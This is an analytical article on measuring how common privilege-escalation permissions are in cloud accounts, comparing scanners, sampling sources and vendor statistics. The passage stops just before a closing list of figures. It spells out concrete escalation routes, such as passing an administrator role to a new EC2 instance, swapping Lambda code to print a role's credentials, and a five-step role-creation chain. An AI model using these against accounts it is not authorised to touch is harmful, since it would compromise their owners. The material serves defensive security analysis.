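# How Common Privilege-Escalation Permissions Are in Real Cloud Accounts

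## Cloud identities, permissions and privilege escalation

A cloud account holds the virtual machines, storage and databases that an organization rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. People and programs work in the account by sending requests, such as "start a machine" or "read this file", and the provider checks each request against a set of permissions before carrying it out. Privilege escalation means using the permissions one has to gain permissions that nobody granted. In a cloud account, this doesn't require a software flaw. An identity can send a series of allowed requests and end up with more power than the person who set it up intended, sometimes with full control of the account.

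Security companies have published figures from under 1% to 99% for how common such permissions are. Much of the spread arises because words like "role" and "overprivileged" vary in meaning between providers and publications.

### Identities, roles and policies

An identity is anything that can make authenticated requests to a cloud account, such as an employee's user, an application or an outside vendor's monitoring system. The two main kinds in AWS are users and roles. A user normally belongs to one person or program and can have a password or a long-lasting access key, while a role has neither. *IAM roles*, a page in the documentation for AWS's permissions service, Identity and Access Management (IAM), describes a role as intended for anyone who needs it. A person, a program or another account that takes on a role receives temporary credentials and acts with the role's permissions. A user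 who does this gives up their own permissions until they leave the role. One role can also take on another, so access can run through a chain of roles.

Permissions come from policies, which are documents listing which actions an identity may perform, on which resources and under which conditions. In one example from AWS, a user may read the files in a storage bucket of confidential data only after signing in with a second authentication factor. An asterisk in place of the resource means every resource. A role has a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do, and a trust policy, which lists who can take on the role. AWS provides some ready-made policies, and customers write the rest.

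Other policies grant no permissions and only limit which ones can take effect. For instance, an organization can forbid an action in all of its accounts at once, and an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere. So a permission that looks dangerous may have no effect in a given account.

Google Cloud and Azure work similarly to AWS, but they use the word "role" differently, which matters when comparing figures. In Google Cloud, a role is a collection of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity, and Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* defines the word the same way. A role in that sense is closer to an AWS policy than to an AWS role. The nearest Google Cloud match to an AWS role attached to a machine is a service account, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes as an account that an application or machine typically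 uses, rather than a person. In Azure, the nearest match is a managed identity, and Microsoft's AWS-to-Azure comparison makes the same match. Microsoft's *What are managed identities for Azure resources?* explains that Azure manages the credentials of these identities, so developers never handle them.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that makes requests | Principal (a user or role, for example) | Principal | Security principal |
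| Identity for a program on a machine | Role | Service account | Managed identity |
| List of permitted actions | Policy | Role | Role definition |
| Link between identity and permissions | Policy attached to the identity | Allow policy on the resource | Role assignment at a chosen scope |

The last row matters because a role granted on a whole Google Cloud project or Azure subscription applies to every resource inside it. The same role can therefore give far more access there than it would on a single resource.

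### How a machine gets its permissions

A program on a virtual machine has to prove its identity to read a storage bucket. A developer could paste an access key into the program, but the key could leak. The usual alternative in AWS is to attach a role to the machine.

AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* explains how to give a role to a machine on EC2, the company's virtual machine service. An administrator creates a role, writes a trust policy that lets EC2 take it on, lists what the role may do, and selects the role when launching the machine or attaches it later. AWS then makes temporary credentials available through the instance metadata service, a local address that programs on the machine can query. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows that a program querying this address with the role's name gets back an access key, a secret key and a session token. AWS replaces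 these credentials automatically and makes the new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires. The standard software development kits retrieve the credentials automatically, so a developer may never see this happen.

The permissions therefore go to the machine, and any program on it that can reach the metadata service can use them, including one that an intruder runs through a bug in a web application. A newer version of the service requires the caller to fetch a token first. This helps against attacks that trick a web server into querying the service for an outsider, but code already running on the machine can fetch the token too. The credentials also keep working after someone copies them elsewhere, and AWS documents how to use them from outside the machine. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), a monitoring company's study of thousands of organizations' cloud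 accounts, gives this kind of theft as the reason to care about what machines are allowed to do.

A machine can have only one role, but many machines can share the same role. Sharing is convenient for administrators, but it means the number of problems found depends on whether roles or machines are counted. For example, one carelessly configured role shared by 400 machines can be counted as one problem or as 400.

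### Four kinds of dangerous access, and excess permission

Publications on cloud security often group several conditions under one label, such as "overprivileged" or "risky". Datadog's study reports four of these conditions separately for virtual machines, which makes it useful for seeing how they differ. However, it combines the same four into one figure for Kubernetes, a system for running applications across groups of machines.

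Administrator access, which is permission to perform every action on every resource in the account, is the easiest condition to recognize. Datadog counts a machine as having it if the machine's role has either AWS's ready-made AdministratorAccess policy or a customer-written policy with a statement that allows all actions on all resources without conditions.

Escalation-capable permissions don't grant full control, but they let their holder gain more privileges. Datadog's example is permission to create a new user with administrator privileges. The holder's policy doesn't grant full control, but the holder can get it by creating the new user and signing in as that user.

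Lateral movement means getting from one machine to others. The permissions that Datadog looks for let an identity open a remote session on any machine in the account, run commands on it or send it a login key. An intruder who moves this way may only reach more machines of the same sort, but if one of them has a stronger role, the intruder can escalate privileges by collecting that role's credentials.

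Broad access to data is the ability to find and read, for example, every storage bucket, database table or stored secret in an account. It gives no control over the account itself, but it may be all a thief needs. It can also lead to privilege escalation, since a store of secrets may well contain an administrator's password. The boundaries between the four conditions depend on what else is in the account, which is one reason two competent analysts can count the same account differently.

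An excess permission is one that an identity holds but does not use or need, whatever it allows. AWS acknowledges that people creating a role for an application sometimes grant more than it requires, and it offers a tool that reads the account's activity logs and drafts a policy containing only the permissions the role has used. This comparison measures use, which is a poor indicator of danger. For example, a web server may have an unused but harmless permission to list the names of machines, while a deployment tool that creates users and attaches policies every day may have no excess permissions and still be able to take over the account. Excess permissions overlap with each of the four conditions, but an identity can have either without the other, so a count of identities with excess permissions sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number that can escalate.

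### An escalation, step by step

A common route to escalation runs through the mechanism that gives machines their roles. AWS's *Granting Permission to Launch EC2 Instances with IAM Roles (PassRole Permission)* describes it with a user called Alice, whose own permissions cover only virtual machines and storage. Suppose that the account also contains a role with administrator access, which a colleague once created for a server that installs software. The escalation then goes like this:

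1. Alice asks AWS to start a new machine and names the administrator role as the one to attach.
2. AWS checks whether Alice may start machines and whether she may pass that particular role to a machine. The second check concerns a permission called PassRole.
3. If both checks succeed, the machine starts, and its metadata service offers the administrator role's credentials to any program that queries it.
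4. Alice logs in to the machine and reads the credentials.
5. With those credentials she can do anything the role can do, including giving her own user administrator access. After that she no longer needs the machine.

EC2 checks for the PassRole permission when somebody launches a machine with a role; there is no separate "pass role" request. The resource part of the policy can restrict Alice to passing one named role, or roles whose names begin in a certain way. An asterisk there lets her pass any role in the account. AWS considers that appropriate for people who already have administrator-level permissions, and advises that everyone else should be able to pass only roles that grant no more than their own permissions.

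The route also requires the account to contain a stronger role whose trust policy lets EC2 assume it. Without such a role, Alice can launch a machine but gains no extra permissions from it. Google Cloud has a close counterpart. A user with the Service Account User role on a service account can attach that account to a machine, and programs on the machine then act with the service account's permissions.

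A policy can grant the permissions for this route even if its name doesn't suggest it. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) of Datadog gives the example of AWSMarketplaceFullAccess. AWS Marketplace is the company's store for other firms' software, so the policy sounds as if it is meant for buyers. AWS describes it as granting full access to the Marketplace "and related services", including EC2. A plausible reason is that much of the software runs on virtual machines in the customer's account, which the buyer has to be able to start. But Tafani-Dereeper points out that an attacker who holds the policy can start a machine, assign it a privileged role and so gain full administrator access.

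AWS warns that its ready-made policies might grant more than a given customer needs, because it writes them for all customers. Customers cannot edit these policies, and when AWS changes one, the change applies to every identity that has it. An administrator who attaches AWSMarketplaceFullAccess to a purchasing clerk's user has probably not considered whether the clerk should have administrator access, and a reviewer who searches the account for policies with "Administrator" in the name will miss this one.

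### What a prevalence figure is made of

Any percentage for dangerous permissions depends on the test that decides whether a case counts, the sample of accounts examined, and the unit of count, which may be machines, identities, roles, clusters, accounts or whole organizations. Changing any one of these can change the percentage substantially.

The five figures below show the extent of this. The first three come from Datadog's 2024 study, the fourth from the security company Tenable (2026), and the last from a 2022 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

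| Figure | Unit of count | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Virtual machines in AWS | Administrator access |
| 2.8% | Virtual machines in AWS | Can escalate to full administrator access |
| Over 18% | Virtual machines in AWS | "Overprivileged": escalation, lateral movement or broad access to data |
| 52% | Non-human identities, such as roles and service accounts | "Critical excessive permissions" |
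| 99% | Cloud users, roles, services and resources | Excess permission |

Datadog's three figures are percentages of the same sample of machines, so they range from under 1% to over 18% only because each applies a different test. The highest figure, for "overprivileged" machines, mostly reflects one condition, broad access to read data, which 17.6% of the machines have.

Datadog's figures and the 99% differ in all three parts, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The figures are compatible, because nearly every identity in an account can hold some permission it never uses while only a few hold one that would let them take over the account.

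When a figure is quoted, its unit is the part most easily lost. Tenable's 18% is the share of organizations with overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can take on immediately, and is unrelated to Datadog's 18% of machines. Tenable gives the 52% as a share of non-human identities, but Information Security Buzz (2026) quotes a Tenable marketing manager who gives it as the share of organizations that have such identities. On the manager's version, an organization with 10,000 machine identities would count in full even if only one of them were bad.

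## How a scan decides that an identity can escalate

To count the identities that can escalate, a program reads an account's settings and classifies each identity. Some programs check only for administrator access. Others work out what an identity could gain through other identities, machines and functions, so two programs can classify the same role differently.

Suppose a build system uses a role called "deployer" to publish new versions of one serverless function, which is code that the cloud provider runs on request (AWS's service for this is Lambda). Each function can have its own role, as a virtual machine can. The deployer role can only replace the function's code and run it. The function just deletes old files every night, but somebody gave its role administrator access to get it working. An intruder who gets hold of deployer can replace the code with a few lines that print the credentials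 of the function's role, run the function, and use those credentials to control the account. A correct test should therefore report that deployer can escalate.

### Looking for administrator policies

The narrowest test checks only whether an identity's policies grant administrator access, as Datadog's does for virtual machines, so it finds the identities that have full control today. The test doesn't flag deployer, because deployer's policy allows only two actions on a single function. It does flag the function's role, but it doesn't link that role to deployer.

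The test can also miss identities that are one request away from full control. An identity that may perform every action in AWS's permissions service, and nothing else, can attach the AdministratorAccess policy to itself. An AWS policy can also allow every action except those it lists. A policy that allows everything except closing the account doesn't match a search for "all actions on all resources", though it gives an intruder almost as much power.

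### Matching a list of dangerous permissions

*AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, published in 2018 by the security-testing company Rhino Security Labs, describes 21 ways to get from limited permissions to administrator access in AWS. Some need only one permission, such as the ability to attach a policy to a user. Others need a combination, such as PassRole and permission to launch a virtual machine, which together can give access to an administrator's credentials.

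Many later scanners rely on this list. Pacu, Rhino's toolkit for attacking AWS accounts, checks for the 21 methods. *Privilege Escalation Findings*, part of the documentation for Salesforce's open-source policy scanner Cloudsplaining, cites Rhino's research as the source of its write-ups. Because both tools draw on the same research, agreement between them only weakly confirms a finding.

A list scan reads policies and flags any identity that has the permissions a known escalation method needs. It flags deployer because replacing a function's code is on the list. Datadog has a rule for that action alone, *Role with privilege escalation by actions 'lambda:UpdateFunctionCode'*. A list scan would flag deployer even if the function's role had no permissions, because it doesn't check the function. A cruder variant sorts permissions by keywords in their names.

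*IAM Vulnerable* shows how much a scan's results depend on the scanner's design. Seth Art, then a tester at the security company Bishop Fox, built a practice account with 31 known escalation paths and compared four tools against it in 2021. Pacu combines an identity's permissions across all its policies, while Cloudsplaining examines one policy at a time. If a user gets PassRole from one policy and permission to launch machines from another, Cloudsplaining misses the escalation path they create together. Neither tool follows chains of roles. If a junior developer can take on a deployer role that can escalate, the developer can escalate too, but a list scan reports only the deployer role.

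### Mapping who can become whom

AWS provides a simulator for checking permissions. *AWSHound* (2026), the security company SpecterOps' introduction to its own scanner, points out that the simulator evaluates one action by one identity at a time, so it can't show that someone could perform the action by first switching to another identity.

PMapper (short for Principal Mapper), which Erik Steringer wrote at the security consultancy NCC Group, uses a graph to find identities that can escalate. NCC Group's *Principal Mapper* describes a graph in which each user or role is a node, and an arrow links one node to another if the first can obtain and use the second's credentials. PMapper finds these links by simulating AWS's permission checks locally, so it accounts for which resources a policy covers and which roles a service may use. According to DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a listing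 from the hacker conference, the tool marks a node as an administrator if that node can perform any operation on any resource. It then searches for non-administrator nodes that have a path to an administrator.

In the example, PMapper draws an arrow from deployer to the function's role, which is an administrator, so it reports deployer. It also reports the junior developer. If the function's role were weak, PMapper would still draw the arrow, but it wouldn't lead to an administrator.

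A separate choice is whether to count identities that can reach an administrator only through another identity, and publications don't always make it consistently. Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate*, which presents a tool built on PMapper, gives an example in which user A can assume role B, and role B can become an administrator. Unit 42 defines an identity as risky if it has any path to an administrator, which fits both A and B, but counts only B. The example account has one or two identities that can escalate, depending on the choice.

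A graph contains only the kinds of arrow its developers thought to include. PMapper missed nine of Art's 31 paths, including one that only required adding a user to a more powerful group. Newer tools include more kinds of arrow. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes more than 150 kinds of relationship across over 20 types of AWS resource.

### Tracing how permissions spread

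The most thorough tests trace how permissions pass between entities (users, groups, roles and services), including transfers an intruder could trigger. In *TAC* (2023, revised 2026), Hu and Khurshid went through AWS's table of more than 14,000 operations and picked out those that can move permissions from one entity to another. They grouped these operations into 219 templates in five categories. Each template consists of a type of entity that gives permissions, a type that receives them, and the operations that can connect the two. In one template, adding a user to a group passes the group's permissions to the user.

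| Category | How an identity gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Asks AWS to grant more | Attaching a policy to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Has a go-between make the request | Updating a CloudFormation stack (a set of resources that AWS manages together) to change a function's role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Forms a link to an entity that already has them | Joining a group | 6 |
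| Code execution | Runs code as another entity | Replacing a function's code | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Creates or resets another entity's credentials | Making a new access key for another user | 7 |

The program TAC turns an account into a "permission-flow graph". The graph contains the account's entities, the permissions each one holds, the possible flows between them, and whether each flow is on or off. A flow from a role to a user is on if the user has taken on the role, and off if the user could but hasn't. The graph leaves out most permissions, keeping only the target, which is the permission an intruder wants, and any permission that can switch on a flow.

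Write A(e) for the permissions that entity e holds. The update rule is then:

A′(e) = A(e) ∪ A(d₁) ∪ A(d₂) ∪ …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the entities with a switched-on flow into e.

Under this rule, each entity keeps its permissions and receives all those held by the entities that pass permissions to it. TAC applies the rule to the whole graph repeatedly until a round adds no permissions. The process always ends because the rule never removes permissions and there is a finite number to add.

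Hu and Khurshid illustrate the method with an example based on the 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One. In a version with three entities, an intruder controls a virtual machine that runs with a server role. The server role is allowed to take on a storage role, and the storage role is allowed to read customer files. The target is reading those files.

1. At the start, the machine holds no permissions directly. The flow from the server role to the machine is on, and the flow from the storage role to the machine is off.
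2. TAC applies the rule. The machine receives the server role's permission to take on the storage role.
3. TAC applies the rule again and nothing changes. As things stand, the machine can't read the files.
4. TAC tries out the permission that the machine has just received, which switches on the flow from the storage role.
5. TAC applies the rule once more. The machine receives permission to read the files, and TAC reports an escalation.

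In general, TAC reports an escalation when it finds a series of permissions, each of which the intruder already has when using it, that ends with the intruder holding the target. Deployer does this in one step by replacing the function's code, which lets permissions flow from the function to deployer. The function already receives every permission its administrator role has.

### How many paths the tools miss

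Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining on three sets of accounts. For the first set, they had a language model write 2,500 fictional accounts, checked by hand that each contained a real escalation path, and set 500 aside for testing. The second set was Art's 31 public paths. The third was two real configurations from a cloud security startup. The table shows the share of escalation paths each tool missed.

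| Tool | 500 synthetic tasks | 31 public tasks | 2 real configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

The 100% figures show that real companies have escalation paths that all three tools miss, but two accounts are too few to show how common such paths are. Both configurations contain a path of five or more steps. Paths that long are hard for the older tools to detect and, as far as anyone has measured, unusual. Even if the startup had picked the two accounts at random, a tool that misses only 22% of paths would fail on both about one time in 20.

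The synthetic accounts also have weaknesses. The real accounts have about 15 times as many connections (18,321 on average, against 1,225), and escalation paths run along connections. Hu and Khurshid describe the two sets as close in scale, which is true only of entities (an average of 137 synthetic against 204 real) and permissions (1,282 against 1,854). The language model also worked from AWS's documentation and published attack research, and the templates came from similar material. TAC may therefore have scored zero partly because the model and the templates relied on similar descriptions of escalation.

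A tool's score on the public set depends heavily on where the 31 paths came from. Twenty-one came from Rhino. Art recalls in Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) that he added the other ten mostly after reading PMapper's source code. Pacu found 21 paths, and the ten it missed appear to be the ones Art added. PMapper therefore has an advantage on this set, but it still missed nine paths.

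Hu and Khurshid's explanation of PMapper's misses is wrong. They write that PMapper only follows users and roles signing in as one another, and so covers nothing in delegation, code execution or credential takeover, but it covers part of each category. The tool's own documentation gives launching a machine to use its role as a standard case, and *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) lists escalation through AWS's service for running commands on machines. In Art's comparison, PMapper detected escalation through replacing a function's code and through creating an access key for another user. Unit 42 found that a later version also detects escalation through updating a CloudFormation stack, which is Hu and Khurshid's own example of delegation. The three categories make up 198 of the 219 templates, so a tool that covered none of them could hardly have found 88% of the synthetic cases. The error affects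 the explanation more than the measurements, since the 29% matches what Art found in 2021.

### Paths of several steps in a bank's accounts

An intruder can also build things that the account doesn't yet contain. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with two departments. An administrator role in department 2 may create and change roles whose names begin with "dept2/", except itself. A bucket of classified files is open only to roles whose names begin with "dept1/". Both policies look careful, but an intruder with the administrator role can read the files in five steps:

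1. Create a new role with a name beginning "dept2/".
2. Write it a policy that allows everything.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the policy that protects the bucket.
5. Read the files.

PMapper's graph has no node for a role that doesn't exist yet. TAC's update rule also fits the fourth step poorly, because the rule only adds permissions and the intruder advances by removing a prohibition.

Shevrin and Margalit use model checking, a technique from hardware and software verification. They write out the account, AWS's rules for allowing a request, and the effect of each useful action as one large logical formula. A solver then looks for a series of actions that reaches a chosen target, first in one step, then in two, and so on. The formula includes organization-wide policies and permissions boundaries (policies that cap what an identity can do). It also allows for a fixed number of new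 resources.

They tried this on the pre-production accounts of a large financial institution, about 100 accounts with around 300 users, roles and similar resources in each. The institution's security team submitted 141 requests, each naming a target such as reading the files in a certain bucket. The solver found no path within ten steps for 42 of them. It found paths for the other 99, and 60% of those paths had only one step. Paths became rarer as they got longer, and only two had five steps.

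An identity with a one-step path already has the target permission, so it isn't escalating, and some of these identities were supposed to have it. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. They warn that the numbers reflect one organization and don't show how common each kind of path is elsewhere. The results also count paths to particular files and message queues, so they can't be used to calculate the share of identities that could take over an account.

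SpecterOps, by contrast, describes a chain in which an intruder changes a function, uses the function's role to send a command to a virtual machine, reads a stored secret and enters another account. Its author says nearly every real AWS path he or she has worked on has this shape. This and the bank's results can both be accurate. The bank's searches counted everything but stayed within single accounts, whereas a specialist may spend most of the time on paths that an ordinary policy review missed. The bank's results are the better guide to prevalence, and they suggest that a tool limited to short paths would miss fewer cases than TAC's two real configurations imply.

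### Counting paths that are blocked

A scan can also report identities that can't escalate, and for a prevalence figure this error may matter more than missed paths. If p is the true share of identities that can escalate, m is the false negative rate and f is the share of safe identities that the scan reports by mistake, then:

reported share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose 30 of 1,000 roles can escalate, and a scan misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would report 24 real cases and about 49 false ones, so the published figure would be about 7% when the true figure is 3%. These error rates are invented, but false reports outnumber missed cases whenever escalation is rare, because there are so many more safe identities to misclassify.

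Hu and Khurshid's tests can't measure f because every one of their 533 test accounts contains an escalation path, so a program that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. They state that all the tools they compared are free of false alarms by design. This is contradicted by Art's comparison, which lists the obstacles each tool took into account as of September 2021.

| Obstacle | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
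|---|---|---|---|
| The permission covers only certain resources | Yes | No | No |
| No suitable role trusts the service | Yes | No | No |
| Another policy denies the action | Yes | Yes | No |
| An organization-wide policy denies the action | Yes | No | No |
| The permission applies only under certain conditions | No | No | No |

Unit 42 used its own tool to add explicit denials blocking the 24 escalation paths that PMapper had found among Art's 31, then ran the scans again. PMapper reported no paths. Pacu reported five, all still open because PMapper had missed them and the tool therefore hadn't blocked them. Cloudsplaining reported the same 19 as before, including 14 false alarms for paths that the denials had closed. It checks each policy separately, so it doesn't account for a denial in another policy.

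An organization-wide ban on replacing function code would make deployer safe, but a list scan would still report it. Conditions are harder to evaluate. If deployer's permissions applied only to requests from the company's network, an intruder inside the build system could use them, but one who had copied the credentials elsewhere could not. A scanner usually can't tell where a request will come from. When their formula doesn't cover a condition, Shevrin and Margalit favor the intruder by assuming that a condition on an allow rule is met and a condition on a deny rule is not. This can produce false alarms, though they found none among the bank's results.

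Some obstacles lie outside the policies. If deployer could replace the code but not run it, the intruder would have to wait for something else to run the function, which happens every night in this account. A search like Shevrin and Margalit's, which assumes the intruder gets the function's credentials only by running it, would miss this path. A denial can also fail for reasons that are easy to overlook. At the bank, a ban that looked sound applied to nobody because someone had apparently copied the policy from another account and left the old account number in it.

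Art considers some false alarms useful. When he wants to find as many potential problems as possible, he uses Pacu and Cloudsplaining because they report escalation paths even when a precondition is missing, and a colleague may later supply it by creating a powerful role. This is a sensible way to look for things to fix, but a percentage based on these reports would include identities that might become dangerous as well as those that already are.

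### A growing catalogue of paths

The list of known paths keeps growing. Rhino Security Labs began with 21 in 2018, and a second part of its *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* added three. Art's practice account had 31 in 2021. By December 2025 his catalogue at Datadog, pathfinding.cloud, had 65, including 27 that no open-source tool he evaluated could detect. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), each documented path comes with a test environment and a script that carries out the attack, which is good evidence that the entries work.

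The number of entries in the catalogue has tripled, but the number of distinct ideas has not, because the catalogue lists variants separately. For example, replacing a function's code is one entry, and replacing the code and running the function is another. Some additions closely resemble older entries. Passing a role to CloudFormation to create a stack was already a known method, and the catalogue adds the same method with stack sets, which create stacks in several accounts. Art writes that nobody had documented this version before. Other entries depend on services that AWS introduced later.

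Each addition to the list can raise a published rate without any change in the accounts. A role that could pass an administrator role to a stack set was equally dangerous in November 2025 and January 2026, but a list scan would have missed it in November and could report it in January. If a company updates its scanner every year and then finds more escalation-capable roles, the increase may come from worse accounts, a better scanner or both. To distinguish these causes, the company would have to run the new list on the old data.

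Scanners that nobody updates, such as PMapper, miss escalation paths. Unit 42 found that PMapper detected 24 of 31 paths, and haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) found that it detected 19 of 57. The haitmg.pl benchmark ranked its own author's scanner first and took 25 of its 57 paths from that scanner's catalogue, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. On the 32 paths from Bishop Fox's set, a different scanner, Prowler, detected the most, with 31.

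## Whose accounts are scanned, and what the percentages count

Even a scanner that made no mistakes would only give a rate for the accounts it could read. Outsiders have no list of all cloud accounts to sample at random, so they use accounts that customers have connected to a product, accounts under investigation after an attack, survey answers from staff, or code that developers have made public. Each source probably biases the rate in a particular direction, and the choice of what to count can change it much more.

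### Customers of a security or monitoring product

The best-known figures come from companies whose products read their customers' cloud settings, which lets the companies run the same test on every connected account. Datadog used data from thousands of organizations in 2024. Unit 42's *IAM Your Defense Against Cloud Threats* covers more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 accounts at 200 organizations, presumably customers of its parent company. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) uses data from the company's own cloud security product.

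People who choose a security product probably care more about security than people who don't. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a service that helped about 115,000 people check their internet-connected devices, lists this self-selection as a limitation that affects any research on a real service. If cloud customers are similar, their accounts are safer than average and the published rates are too low for cloud accounts in general. Customers can also leave some accounts unconnected to the product, so the sample is likely to miss forgotten test accounts, which are quite likely to be poorly secured.

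The rates could also be too high, because companies with large, messy sets of accounts have more need of such a product, and some companies buy one just after an incident. On balance the rates are probably too low, but this is a judgment by analogy, since none of the three vendors compares its customers with anyone else.

Datadog's sample should suffer less from self-selection, because it includes customers who bought only infrastructure monitoring or log storage. In 2024, 22% of the organizations in it didn't enforce the newer, token-based version of the metadata service on any of their AWS virtual machines, which would be unlikely if the sample were made up of unusually careful organizations.

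### Accounts under investigation

Companies that respond to break-ins examine accounts in great detail, but only after something has gone wrong. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred contributors. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a case enters the data only if an attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the details reached a contributor. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't mean an organization has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. Likewise, the share of breached accounts that contain an escalation-capable role can't be used as the figure for all accounts.

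For escalation, the bias is probably upward, because an intruder who can escalate does more damage and so is more likely to cause an investigation. Suppose that 2.8% of machines can escalate, as Datadog found, and that a break-in on one of those machines is five times as likely to end up in an investigator's files. Escalation-capable machines would then make up about 13% of the machines in the files:

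(0.028 × 5) / (0.028 × 5 + 0.972) ≈ 0.126

The factor of five is invented, and the true factor could be below one if intruders with full control often switch off the logs and go undetected. Martin-Vegue also warns against assuming that breached organizations had worse security than average, since some had decent defenses but were unlucky, and others faced determined attackers.

A larger sample reduces random error but not sampling bias. Verizon puts the random error in its breach percentages at no more than 0.9 percentage points, and states in the same passage that its sampling is biased.

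Figures from different kinds of source also get mixed. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) covers Unit 42's work on security incidents, but also reports that 99% of more than 680,000 cloud identities had excessive permissions. A reader could easily assume that those identities belonged to recently breached companies. The figure matches one that Unit 42 published in 2022 from a scan of 200 organizations, which were not selected for having been breached, as far as the summary of that scan shows.

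### Surveys of staff

A survey measures what employees believe about their accounts and are willing to report. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of security research on Australian small businesses, identifies two biases in such answers: people tend to give answers that reflect well on them, and they can't report what they don't know. The second bias matters especially for escalation, because an administrator who doesn't know that AWSMarketplaceFullAccess allows it could attach that policy to a purchasing clerk's user and honestly answer that the clerk can't take over the account.

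Surveys therefore probably understate how common permissions that allow privilege escalation are. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of research on how attackers control malware, also notes that surveys get most of their responses from large companies, which can afford to gather the data. The Australian review adds that researchers often group small businesses with better-resourced medium-sized ones, so little is known about small businesses separately.

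Survey results sometimes appear beside scan results with little to distinguish them. Tenable's article gives the share of organizations using AI tools for business (55%, from a survey) just before the share with overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can take on (18%, from scans). Tenable, which sells "exposure management", also commissioned a survey called *State of Cloud and AI Security 2025*, in which 58% of respondents reported adopting it. That figure does not measure the permissions in their accounts.

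### Public code

Researchers who can't access live accounts can study the permissions that developers write in public projects. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) did this for serverless applications on GitHub, narrowing a very large number of repositories down to 789 applications.

| What Yeboah-Duako and Datta kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| Repositories tagged "serverless" | 167,290 |
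| Those with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks) and created in 2014 or later | 5,227 |
| Those using one deployment tool, the Serverless Framework | 1,273 |
| Applications in these repositories that their program could read | 3,363 |
| Applications for AWS in one of three programming choices (JavaScript or TypeScript, Python, Go) | 2,244 |
| Those declaring a policy for at least one function | 886 |
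| Those that got through the whole analysis | 789 |

The star requirement removes most abandoned experiments, and 69% of the repositories that passed it had been updated within the past year. This probably favors better-maintained projects and lowers the rate. But much public code consists of examples meant to be easy to try, and broad permissions make them easier to run, which may raise the rate. Public code also doesn't show organization-wide denials that would block a permission in a real account, and nobody knows how many of these applications are running.

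The cut from 2,244 applications to 886 probably affects the percentage most. It removed 1,358 applications with no declared policy, which may well need few permissions, so leaving them out raises the percentage. Of the 789 applications counted in the end, 376 (48%) had permissions they didn't need. If none of the 1,358 had unneeded permissions, including them would lower the share to about 18%. Both figures are shares of applications, not accounts, and a single account can run dozens of applications or none.

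Percentages from public code are probably biased upward, but the case for this is weaker than it is for investigated accounts. The main advantage of public code is that other researchers can check the work, which they can't do with a vendor's customer data.

### What the sellers gain

Security vendors have a commercial reason to describe the problems they fix as common. *Command & Control* mentions that critics have often suspected them of over-reporting for this reason. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) cites Christey and Martin, who ran two well-known collections of software vulnerabilities, as saying that some statistics in their field were pure speculation aimed at justifying security budgets.

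The cloud reports give some support to this suspicion. Unit 42 calls its results "shocking", and its first recommendation is a type of security suite that its parent company sells. Tenable's article follows its findings with the product features that address them. But a seller can get a high number without inventing data, because it chooses the threshold. Unit 42 counts a permission as excessive after 60 days without use. Under that rule, a role that prepares quarterly accounts has excessive permissions for part of every quarter, and so does a role for restoring backups after a disaster if it hasn't been used for 60 days.

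Counting organizations with at least one case also nearly always gives a higher percentage than counting the machines or identities affected. The three headline figures on the page for Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 18%, 86% and 82%, all count organizations this way. Such figures are still reasonable to publish, because a security manager is responsible for a whole organization and one bad role can be enough to compromise it.

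A company's commercial interest doesn't determine what it finds. Datadog also sells cloud security, yet it reported that under 1% of AWS machines had administrator access and that the risky machine settings it tracks had become less common since the previous year. It published many of the permission combinations it searched for, so anyone with access to an account can repeat much of the test. Academics can have something to promote too. Yeboah-Duako and Datta use their own tool, PrivLess, and lead with the finding that developers could remove 99.65% of the permissions granted, a figure that depends heavily on a minority of applications.

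For now, nearly everything known about live accounts comes from vendors, so ignoring their figures would usually leave very little data. Hu, Khurshid and colleagues report that organizations in fields such as healthcare, finance and government are often unwilling to show outsiders their full settings, and cite surveys in which over 90% of organizations had concerns about sharing them. Their own tests included only two real configurations. They also built a version of their detector that works from part of an account's settings and queries the customer about one permission at a time, which the customer can decline to answer. This might eventually help independent researchers study more accounts.

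### One set of accounts, four percentages

Suppose a scanner examines three companies and makes no errors. In company A, 18 of 900 machines share a role that allows privilege escalation. In company B, 10 of 80 machines share such a role. Company C has 20 machines and no such role.

| | Machines | Machines that can escalate | Roles | Roles that can escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 900 | 18 (2%) | 10 | 1 |
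| Company B | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 10 | 1 |
| Company C | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 25 | 2 |

A report on these companies could truthfully give any of four figures:

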